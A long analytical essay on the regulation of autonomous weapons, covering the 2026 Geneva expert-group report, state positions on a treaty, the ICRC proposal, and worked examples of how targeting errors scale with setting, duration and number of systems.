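Several delegates described the final version using the phrase "control and human judgment". Strictly, "human" now applies only to the judgment, so a government might one day argue that software can exercise the control. France, however, reads the report as confirming that humans exercise it.

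In the December draft, states "should" ensure human judgement and control through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements
- safeguards so that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
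- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

The measure on scale summarizes the defined-bounds approach. It goes further than Directive 3000.09, whose general standard covers time and area but not the number of attacks. But it sets no figures, and the word "should" leaves states considerable discretion. The imagined munition that hunts rocket launchers could meet every item on the list, provided that its users could anticipate and control its effects. It would not need a radio link, because a self-destruct mechanism would be enough. In this respect the draft is looser than the Senate committee's bill, which would require that operators be able to intervene.

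It is uncertain how many of these measures reached the adopted report. The July 2026 draft had already removed the restriction on targets from the last item, and in August the ICRC asked for a version of that restriction to be restored. Norway said that requirements for human authorisation of material changes to mission and target parameters had been dropped, and France pointed to the same omission. There is only indirect evidence on whether the four limits on scale were kept. Brazil said that the report contains a baseline of measures on control, Norway said that it lists only some of the relevant measures, and the ICRC said that it restates general rules without the specific guidance that developers and users need. Maat for Peace, a non-governmental organisation, was still asking for limits on time, area and target type after the report was adopted. It is therefore unclear whether 128 states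 have endorsed the four limits.

The December draft also called for realistic testing, training, and measures to counter automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. It stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. The ICRC says the adopted report keeps this principle.

The adopted report also refers to legal reviews of weapons, but a provision on reviewing them again after modification was dropped. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to review modified systems. The Pentagon's own directive is stricter, since it already requires a new senior review after substantial changes. Dropping the provision matters because better AI will often reach a weapon as a software update, long after the original review.

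### The case for a treaty

Support for a treaty grew quickly, although the published counts measure slightly different things. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number of states ready to negotiate at 76. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of binding rules. Stop Killer Robots itself wants such a treaty, and a majority has no formal power under the consensus rule, but the counts show that the resistance comes from a minority.

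Austria wants a treaty for the sake of legal clarity. It fears that if each government interprets the general duties for itself, a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. Directive 3000.09 and the ICRC's proposal lend some support to this, since both start from the same law of war but differ widely. New Zealand adds that a treaty would create common standards and a more durable framework. A department can rewrite a directive in 90 days, but changing a treaty means persuading the other parties.

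Many of these states also think further talks without a mandate to negotiate would achieve little. Austria said another round of deliberation would not settle the questions left over from September. Norway argued that states could resolve them during negotiations, with specialists meeting alongside the diplomats, as in the negotiations on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

Some states in this camp would accept provisions that are not binding. Norway wants a mix of prohibitions, regulations and practical guidelines, and Switzerland would accept binding and political commitments in one package. Such a combination could suit autonomous weapons fairly well, because a treaty could fix the prohibitions while guidance on testing or software updates changed with the technology.

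The ICRC has made the most developed proposal. It has two tiers, because the ICRC thinks that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable under any conditions and that the acceptability of others depends on how people use them. The first tier would prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. The ICRC's August paper defines weapons that target people as those triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC doubts that anyone could use such weapons without a serious risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

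All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions on their targets, surroundings, supervision and scale of use. Limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature addresses the problem that other objects can become military objectives and then cease to be. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries troops for a while, then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes.

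The ICRC acknowledges that parts of its scheme go beyond existing law, and this is its main difference from the states that oppose a treaty. It still urged states to adopt the weaker text and fix the gaps in negotiations. After states adopted the text, the ICRC's delegate told them that the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", so the only sensible next step was to create the instrument.

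### The case against new binding rules

Russia objects most directly. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that Russia sees no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. He added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to limit. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Such a rule would set almost no common standard, since a state could comply by supervising a weapon constantly or by choosing a few settings before launch.

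The American position in September was less blunt and did not reject every possible instrument. The United States praised the definition of the weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment, and asked for more work on how existing rules apply. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more annual sessions, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their obligations.

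While the group was drafting, the American delegate also insisted that the text state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything else. The demand is reasonable, because a badly worded restatement could confuse the law or appear to create duties that a state never accepted. But it makes safeguards that go beyond present law, such as predictability and explainability, easy to remove even if they would make weapons safer. Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

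Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its view that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under this reading, a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier, for example to navigate or protect itself. This is closer to Italy's description of indirect control than to the ICRC's demand for effective supervision.

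Türkiye also said that "must" in the text only restates the obligations each state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks and legal reviews, and did not want to take on its duties indirectly. It opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty and doesn't want the report to oblige anyone to share source code or training data. The objection to sharing may cause trouble later, because outsiders would find it hard to check a claim about a weapon's accuracy without some access to how its makers built and tested it.

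India stands between the camps. It considers the agreed elements a strong and balanced foundation but wants the group to continue deliberating, with enough time to keep up with the technology. It warns against stigmatising emerging technologies or impeding legitimate research, and points out that states face different security situations. India would also like governments to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Such comparisons would be useful even without a treaty, because little is public about American reviews.

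In a much shorter statement, China supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the Convention and called for a next mandate that everyone could accept. It did not say whether the rules should be binding or what they should prohibit, so the statement does not clearly place China on either side.

Singapore made perhaps the best practical argument against moving too soon. Its delegate agreed that many would see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but said it would hardly be effective without the states that have significant autonomous weapons. Supporters can reply that a treaty may influence countries that don't join, as they often argue the landmine treaty has. Even so, if the main producers ignored a strict treaty, most of the weapons it was meant to cover would remain without limits.

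### The November 2026 mandate

The parties review the Convention every five years, and their Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper on the options. Brazil and Ireland had already called a simple extension of the old mandate unacceptable. On 18 November the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

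The parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group itself will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and JURIST also names those two countries.

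Supporters of a treaty got a group that must now produce an instrument, rather than list elements of one. The United States got the multi-year mandate it had asked for, without a commitment to a treaty. But the expert group also works by consensus, so the states that blocked a decision in November can block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028. They have less reason to do so if the draft mostly restates existing law. Supporters of a treaty may therefore have to choose between a binding text with few new limits and a stricter one that is not legally binding.

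### The General Assembly, the Political Declaration and British policy

States also discuss autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote and no single country can block a resolution. Its resolutions on the subject do not bind states, but they can cover issues that a text on humanitarian law leaves out. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly mentions the risk that such weapons lower the threshold for conflict or spread to armed groups. It also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

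If the Geneva talks keep failing to reach consensus, a majority of states could start negotiations in the General Assembly instead. Russia says that discussing the weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, and India warns against parallel sets of rules. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate, but under the Convention, because splitting the work could deepen divisions.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, avoids the consensus problem in a different way, because governments join by endorsing it and none can veto it. It isn't legally binding. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems that propose targets. Endorsing states say that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and that each system should have well-defined uses and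 be tested for them. They also say that states should check that safety features have not deteriorated in systems that keep learning or are continuously updated. This is useful guidance on changing software, which the Geneva report covers in little detail. But the declaration sets no limits on targets, area or duration, and provides no way to check whether states comply.

Britain's statement welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate that builds on it and commands broad support, but did not call for a treaty. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the policy, this involvement may be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operating parameters in advance. The policy is unusually clear on this point, on which the Geneva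 text is a compromise. A British crew that could no longer contact a munition after launching it could still satisfy the policy, but only through the choices it had made about where the munition could go, how long it could search and what it could attack.

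## Limits on what may be attacked

A limit on targets restricts the kinds of things an autonomous weapon may attack when no person has chosen the individual target. The ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, and never on people. Directive 3000.09 doesn't list permitted targets, but it requires senior review of weapons that select people as targets, even if an operator supervises them. The case for both rules rests partly on the difficulty of telling some targets from their surroundings, so better AI could weaken it.

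### From a sensor reading to an attack

The Harpy checks radar signals against its library by comparing features such as their frequency and the length and spacing of their pulses. If a weapon finds tanks with a camera, its software first picks out the parts of the image that might be vehicles, then scores each one for how closely it resembles the tanks in its training data. The weapon treats anything that scores above a set threshold as a tank. It may also check that the object is inside the permitted area before it attacks. With a lower threshold, the weapon detects more of the real tanks, including half-hidden ones, but it also mistakes more tractors and excavators for tanks.

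According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on whether its target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurate its sensor is, how reliably its software triggers a strike, and how accurately the strike lands. Better AI mostly improves the software, and it can't correct a profile that doesn't fit the legal definition. If an army sets a weapon to attack white pickup trucks because the enemy drives them, better software will make the weapon hit white pickup trucks more reliably, including those driven by civilians.

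Incoming missiles are among the easiest targets to recognise, because very little else flies low and fast towards a warship. A radar has to transmit to work, and its signal helps to identify it. A tank sends out no such signal, but few civilian vehicles have tracks, armour and a large gun. Trucks are harder still, because soldiers may drive the same model as builders and aid workers, and the cargo or passengers that make a truck a lawful target may not show up on any sensor.

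In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow judged that existing systems could already tell military from civilian equipment reliably in air combat, in anti-submarine warfare and in attacks on artillery and air defences. But he noted that a weapon could correctly identify a tank or warship that it should not attack. Some towns park old tanks in playgrounds for children to climb on, and neutral warships pass through the waters of countries at war. He therefore had more trust in weapons that seek a few distinctive types of target inside a carefully drawn area.

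### Twenty tanks in traffic

The number of mistakes a weapon makes depends heavily on what else is in the area it searches. Suppose the software on a group of loitering munitions detects 99 per cent of the tanks in view and wrongly classes 1 per cent of non-targets as targets (its false-positive rate). The munitions search a district with 2,000 vehicles, 20 of which are tanks.

The software flags 99 per cent of the 20 tanks and 1 per cent of the 1,980 other vehicles, which is 19.8 vehicles in each case. Half of the alerts are therefore wrong, and because nobody checks them, about half of the attacks would hit something other than a tank.

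The same munitions then search an area near the front that most civilians have left. It contains 40 vehicles, and again 20 are tanks. The munitions still give about 20 correct alerts, but 1 per cent of the other 20 vehicles is only 0.2, so they would average one mistake in every five such searches.

Now suppose that engineers cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent:

| Vehicles in the area | False-positive rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
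|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 19.8 | 19.8 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 40 | 1% | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 19.8 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The number of wrong alerts is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of non-targets. Better recognition lowers the rate, and a limit on the setting lowers the number of non-targets. In the busy district, the better software prevents about 18 wrong attacks, but an army that kept the old software and stayed out of the district would make even fewer. Matching that result in the district through better recognition alone would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent, or one mistake in 10,000 vehicles.

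The limit also keeps some of its value after the software improves, because the better software still makes about a hundredth as many mistakes in the emptier area as in the busy district. That doesn't prove the limit should stay where it is. If the alternative in the busy district were an artillery barrage, two wrong alerts might do less harm.

Limiting the type of target reduces wrong alerts mainly by lowering the false-positive rate. If the munitions searched for army pickups instead of tanks, and the software mistook 10 per cent of the other vehicles in the district for army pickups, it would produce 198 wrong alerts.

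The example assumes that the software checks each vehicle once. In a long search it would check many times, and the errors could add up. The example also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, but real ones tend to cluster. If the software confuses one model of excavator with a tank, it may flag nearly every excavator of that model. A road crew using that model would then face an error rate far above the average of 0.1 per cent.

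### Decoys, camouflage and unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. Software trained to recognise tanks in summer fields may do worse in snow, in smoke, or after crews have covered their tanks with branches and metal cages. If snow raised the false-positive rate in the example from 0.1 per cent back to 1 per cent, wrong alerts would rise from 2 to about 20 in the busy district, but only from 0.02 to 0.2 in the emptier area. Limits on the setting therefore also provide some protection if test results prove too optimistic.

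The ICRC says users must understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors and software. It considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy may hack them, feed them false signals or otherwise deceive them. In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, a Future of Life Institute paper, Jones (2020) finds it hard to imagine any training data that could approximate the confusion of war. Jones expects the problem to get worse when opposing autonomous weapons meet, since each side will design its systems to behave unpredictably.

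That is a good argument against relying on one test result everywhere. It is weaker against a munition limited to attacking one type of radar in one desert, because the training data only has to cover that desert and the tricks an enemy might try there.

Decoys cause a different kind of error, because the enemy chooses how many there are. Suppose the enemy puts 30 inflatable tanks with heaters inside them in the district, and the software mistakes 90 per cent of them for real tanks. That adds 27 wrong alerts, however rarely the software mistakes an ordinary lorry for a tank. A strike on a decoy in an empty field only wastes a munition, but a strike on one beside a block of flats endangers the residents.

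Camouflage hides real targets, so it mainly reduces the number of correct alerts. If the software detected only half of the tanks, the original munitions would produce 10 correct alerts and about 20 false ones in the busy district. An army might respond by lowering the detection threshold to find more tanks, but this would also produce more false alerts.

These figures are invented to show how the errors arise, not to estimate how often real weapons make them. The ICRC describes the effects of countermeasures without giving error rates. Better AI should help with many of these errors. A system that combines a camera with radar could reject a balloon that looks like a target on camera but reflects radio waves differently from steel. But an enemy can test its decoys on similar software and keep the designs that work. Gains against decoys may therefore not last as long as gains against ordinary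 confusion, since civilian lorries aren't redesigned to fool the software.

### Why people are harder

An anti-personnel autonomous weapon finds people the same way other autonomous weapons find objects, by matching data to a target profile. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) gives weight, heat signature and movement patterns as examples of data such a weapon might use.

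Part of the difficulty is ordinary object recognition. Sparrow points out that a weapon would have to distinguish someone with an assault rifle from someone with a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Better software and sharper cameras should solve much of that problem.

They would help less with the next step, because carrying a rifle does not make someone a lawful target. Hunters and police officers carry guns, and in some places men carry them as a matter of honour. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Video of the theft could look exactly the same whatever his motive, but he is still a protected civilian if he wants to sell the weapons. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so.

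In a war between uniformed armies, an autonomous weapon would more often identify soldiers correctly. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, accepts this, though he thinks most conflicts now are less orderly. But uniforms don't show whether a soldier has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight, and an unconscious soldier may look like one lying in ambush. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since according to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

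One proposed remedy is a "surrender beacon", a device that soldiers would switch on when they stop fighting. Sparrow finds the idea more practical for vehicles than for people. The beacon would not protect a soldier who passed out before switching it on.

In 2016 Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making these distinctions without human-level intelligence. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so his remark is better read as an old forecast than as a permanent limit. A system that watched a scene for several minutes might well notice that a man had stopped moving and that someone was bandaging him. But it cannot recover facts that its sensors never recorded, such as why the thief wanted the guns. Neither could a soldier watching the same video, though a soldier on the spot can sometimes shout a warning or wait.

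The ICRC bases its proposed ban on these weapons partly on such difficulties. It adds that if the weapons can't recognise soldiers who are surrendering or helpless, using them in swarms could amount to fighting on the basis that nobody will survive, which the law forbids. Better recognition would weaken both arguments.

The ICRC also cites the treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a precedent for treating weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at objects. The comparison is fair for a crude weapon that attacks anyone it detects, but less helpful for judging one that can tell a medic from a rifleman, which no pressure mine could do.

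Heyns draws a different lesson from anti-personnel mines. He says a ban is right because the risk of abuse is so high, even though someone could conceivably use a mine lawfully in a particular case. Better recognition might increase that risk for autonomous weapons, because software that can recognize and spare the wounded might also let a government pick out and kill members of one ethnic group. Jones warns that such weapons could select people by age, gender or ethnicity.

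### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from how badly people behave in war. He is convinced that machines can come to respect the law better than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfect.

Arkin's most persuasive reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first, whereas a robot could hold its fire and risk being destroyed. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine more information than a person can, and to act without anger or fear. They need not share the human habit of interpreting new facts to fit expectations, which he believes contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

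Arkin supports this with a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on troops deployed in Iraq. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

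These figures show that the human standard is low, but they don't measure machines. They also concern abuse and attitudes more than mistaken identity, which is the main worry with a munition that searches for targets. Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" engineers still have to solve. His argument and the ICRC's performance argument therefore both depend on how accurately machines can make this distinction, and large gains in accuracy would strengthen his and weaken the ICRC's.

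Some of the benefits don't require autonomy. A person who controls an armed robot by radio can also hold fire without risking their life. Arkin would answer that distance brings its own problems, since he cites abuses by crews of remotely operated drones and worries about "numbed killing". But then autonomous weapons should be compared with remote operators as well as with frightened infantrymen.

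Accuracy also would not guarantee the caution that Arkin hopes for. An army decides how certain an identification must be before a robot fires, and it may accept less certainty to avoid losing an expensive machine each time a stranger turns out to be hostile. A rule requiring the robot to wait would do more to ensure caution than better cameras would.

Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons shouldn't be judged by comparing them with soldiers. If one unit negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it can't excuse itself by pointing out that other units kill three. Because innocent lives are at stake, he says, the standard should arguably be perfection. Heyns disagrees because people don't meet that standard either, but he would scrutinize the machines more closely than the average soldier.

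Sparrow is right that a better average record doesn't excuse a careless attack. But commanders who send soldiers into a town also know that some will make mistakes, and nobody concludes that every such order is unlawful. If a weapon made far fewer mistakes than any available alternative, demanding perfection could lead to more civilian deaths. Sparrow accepts that fewer mistakes would strengthen the case for the weapons for anyone who mainly wants to reduce those deaths, but he thinks other things matter too.

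### The objection from dignity

Heyns separates the question of whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should hold the power of life and death over people. The second question also applies to soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners focus on this second question, because the argument about distinguishing civilians from combatants is open to "technological fixes" and implies that the weapons are acceptable as long as they harm no civilians.

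One version of the objection is that somebody must consider each killing. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law of war already implicitly requires human judgement, through the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature decides in advance that everyone in a certain category must die and no judge may consider the individual case. He says an autonomous weapon likewise kills by a decision that someone made in the abstract.

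War already involves a lot of killing by category. Heyns accepts that commanders may target people because they belong to the enemy's forces, without showing that each one is an immediate threat. He also accepts that a human need not deliberate over every shot. He describes a weapon that enters a building and kills one commander whom a person has identified, sparing the civilians inside, and thinks it could be acceptable if it strikes soon after launch. His objection therefore depends on how specific the human decision was, and greater accuracy does not change that.

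Another version of the argument concerns mercy. Heyns argues that human soldiers sometimes refuse to kill even when the law permits it, and that autonomous weapons would remove this last barrier. His example is the German pilot Franz Stigler, who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety, though he could lawfully have shot it down. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI similarly warns that such weapons could turn a legal permission to use force into an instruction to use it.

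Engineers could program a weapon to spare some lawful targets, such as retreating soldiers, but it would spare only those someone had thought of in advance. People sometimes show mercy, but they also sometimes take revenge, and anyone counting lives would need to know which happens more often. Heyns sees value in the possibility of mercy even if it rarely saves anyone, because without it the person under attack has nobody to appeal to.

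In his version of the argument, Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to argue that even enemies must respect each other as people, and that this relationship seems to be missing if a machine chooses whom to kill. He then raises a serious difficulty for his own argument. If the weapon is only a tool, the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know who will die either, and few people think this alone makes firing it wrong.

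Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on shared customs. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets this hostility as a belief that such killing treats human beings like vermin. He admits that relying on custom makes the case weaker than many critics would like, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

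Better AI could strengthen or weaken Sparrow's argument. As weapons make more complex choices, it becomes harder to regard them as mere tools and more plausible that no human being decided who should die. But customs change, and people who had spent years trusting AI with medical and legal decisions might come to think it less degrading to be killed by an accurate weapon than by a nervous conscript.

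Critics also doubt that dignity counts only against these weapons. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* asks whether a precise weapon that kills at once might be more dignified than a crude one that leaves its victim to die slowly. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) criticises the dignity arguments, treating them as claims that combatants have moral rights beyond those in the law of war. However, Perišić (2025) finds that opponents of a ban do not necessarily believe the weapons respect dignity, but think for various reasons that other solutions may be more appropriate.

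It is also unclear which targets the objection would rule out. Jones accepts autonomous missile defence because its target is not a human being, but many military objects have people inside. If it is wrong to kill a soldier without a human decision about that soldier, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon may destroy a tank with a crew of four. Heyns extends his concern to people whom a weapon kills incidentally, so his argument seems to support more than a ban on anti-personnel weapons. Sparrow's version fits such a ban better, since hunting human bodies may express a contempt that attacking a vehicle does not.

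### A sentry gun with very few errors

If a sentry gun guarding a fence shot far fewer civilians in realistic trials than human guards do, and recognised surrender and wounds more reliably, the ICRC's doubts about sensors would carry little weight against that gun at that fence. Arkin's prediction would have come true, at least there. The risk that a government would turn the gun on its own citizens would remain, and so would the objection that no person decided on the killing.

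At a fence, though, an army could get most of the benefit and still have a human decide whether to fire. A guard in a shelter could review the gun's assessment and approve each shot, holding fire in doubtful cases. A ban on autonomous fire would take away little of the benefit unless an attack came too fast for the guard to respond or cut the guard's connection to the gun.

It is harder to decide whether to ban a munition that hunts infantry beyond the reach of a radio link. If it killed fewer civilians than the artillery an army would otherwise use, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Heyns accepts that the number of extra deaths might be very large but would still keep the ban. He compares it to the ban on torture, which human rights law upholds even if torture might save lives in a particular case. He also cites Germany's constitutional court, which struck down a law that let the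 defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because of the dignity of the people on board.

Those passengers were innocent, however, whereas the law of war already permits attacks on enemy infantry. The comparison shows that a legal system need not decide everything by counting lives, but not that sparing soldiers a death chosen by software justifies the civilian deaths a less accurate weapon would cause.

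## Limits on area, duration and number of attacks

Limits on area, duration and number of attacks restrict how many chances an autonomous weapon has to attack the wrong thing. They keep the situation close to the one the commander assessed before launch, and they cap the harm if the weapon or the assessment is wrong.

### Why time and distance matter

Before a crew launches a loitering munition, it checks the search area for civilians, but the check goes out of date as people move. A car at 60 km/h covers 30 km in half an hour, so for a half-hour search the crew has to consider traffic up to 30 km away. For a two-hour search, the distance is 120 km and the circle is 16 times as large.

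Targets also move while a weapon is in flight. According to Robert Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), if the anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s didn't find a ship where the crew expected one, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A longer flight therefore meant a larger search area, which was more likely to contain other ships.

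*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that limits on where and how long a weapon operates help commanders rely on their planning assumptions until the strike. It gives no general figure for hours or square kilometres, because the right limit depends on the weapon and the place. An assessment of an empty stretch of sea may stay accurate all day, but one of a town may be wrong within minutes.

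Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, focuses on limiting the harm a weapon can do when it fails. He defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before someone corrects it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can go and how long people need to step in.

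Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same radar seeker and targeting software. If the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian radars for enemy ones, a Harpy can make only one wrong attack, because it destroys itself. A drone that carries several missiles and stays up for 8 to 24 hours could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles, so the same fault could do several times the damage.

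### Fences, clocks and ammunition

A geofence is a boundary that the weapon's software compares with the weapon's position. A time-out ends the mission after a set period, and an engagement cap ends it after a set number of attacks. All three require the weapon to deactivate itself at the limit by flying home, disarming itself or self-destructing.

Existing weapons have limits of this kind. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, describes a torpedo, the MU90, that is programmed not to operate above a certain depth, which should keep it away from surface ships. Some sea mines shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active until the battery dies. The C-RAM, an American gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and its computer works out zones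 in which it may fire. Its rounds self-destruct if they miss.

Tight limits on area and time can make up for a large number of attacks. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions, each of which can pick out and attack an armoured vehicle. But they attack within seconds and within an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres. The Pentagon counts the bomb as semi-autonomous because the crew has chosen the group of vehicles.

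The LOCAAS, an American munition for hunting mobile missile launchers, had much more freedom. It could fly about 110 km and then search 160 square kilometres, or more if the launchers were closer and it had fuel left. It did well in tests, but according to Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in wider or longer searches. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

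All these limits can fail. A geofence depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, which an enemy can corrupt by jamming or faking satellite navigation signals. A crew can type in the wrong coordinates, or draw the fence correctly around an area that refugees later enter. The limits may also cover too little of what the weapon does. A speaker at the ICRC meeting gave the example of a ground robot that has strict limits on its target but none on its route, and so could do damage by driving through a village on the way.

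Time-outs depend on a clock and on software that handles it correctly. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Scharre points out that everybody knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software. Even when a time-out works, the self-destruct charge can fail and leave a hazardous unexploded munition behind.

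Bugs or hacking can defeat an engagement cap set in software, so physical caps are more robust. A munition with one warhead can't attack twice, whatever its software does, and a drone without fuel can't stay in the air. But physical limits are crude. The LOCAAS, for example, had enough fuel to search a wider area when it flew a shorter distance to get there, regardless of how many civilians were nearby.

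### A simple model of exposure

The risk of an accident over a whole campaign is the chance of one on each occasion multiplied by the number of occasions. For wrongful attacks, this gives a simple formula:

expected wrongful attacks = non-targets met per hour × false-positive rate × hours × number of systems

The US Department of Defense's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) similarly says that expected civilian harm depends partly on which civilians are in the area while the weapon is operating and how well the weapon selects its targets.

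Take a weapon that meets 50 civilian vehicles an hour and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. In half an hour it meets 25 vehicles, so it should make 0.025 wrongful attacks, or one in every 40 such missions. The table shows what happens as the exposure grows, and what a tenfold improvement in the software would allow:

| Systems | Hours | False-positive rate | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
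| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.025 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.025 |

These figures assume that the weapon has enough ammunition to act on every mistake. A single-use munition can make at most one wrongful attack, so the figure of 1.2 doesn't apply to it. If it searched all day without finding a real target, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack.

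The formula also shows a weakness in the case for time limits. If targets turn up at a steady rate, doubling the length of a search doubles the number of targets found but leaves the number of wrongful attacks per tank destroyed unchanged. Splitting one long search into ten short ones makes no difference on average unless the crew checks the area again each time. The case for a time limit therefore rests mainly on the worst case and on assessments going out of date, neither of which the formula includes.

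The last row of the table shows the basic argument for loosening limits as AI improves, which is that a weapon with a tenth of the error rate can search for ten times as long at the same expected harm. But this works only if the error rate stays the same everywhere the weapon searches. Suppose it spends one of its five hours over a market town, where it meets 500 vehicles and unfamiliar clutter raises the false-positive rate back to 0.1 per cent. That hour alone adds 0.5 expected wrongful attacks, bringing the total to 0.52, about 20 times the figure for the original half-hour search.

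Even if the rate holds, only the average stays the same. If the software has an undiscovered fault, a weapon with several missiles now has ten times as long to fire them by mistake.

The error rate may be a bad estimate. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 that NASA staff put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. NASA lost a second shuttle less than 100 missions later. If the engineers were about right, a limit based on management's figure would have been a thousand times too loose.

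### The same fault in every weapon

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. These two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the Patriots' 11 engagements, but they were a tiny fraction of the opportunities for a mistake. Sixty batteries were in the field, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between them. Scharre notes that an error rate of 1 in 10,000 might sound safe to an official but could mean hundreds of friendly aircraft lost at that scale.

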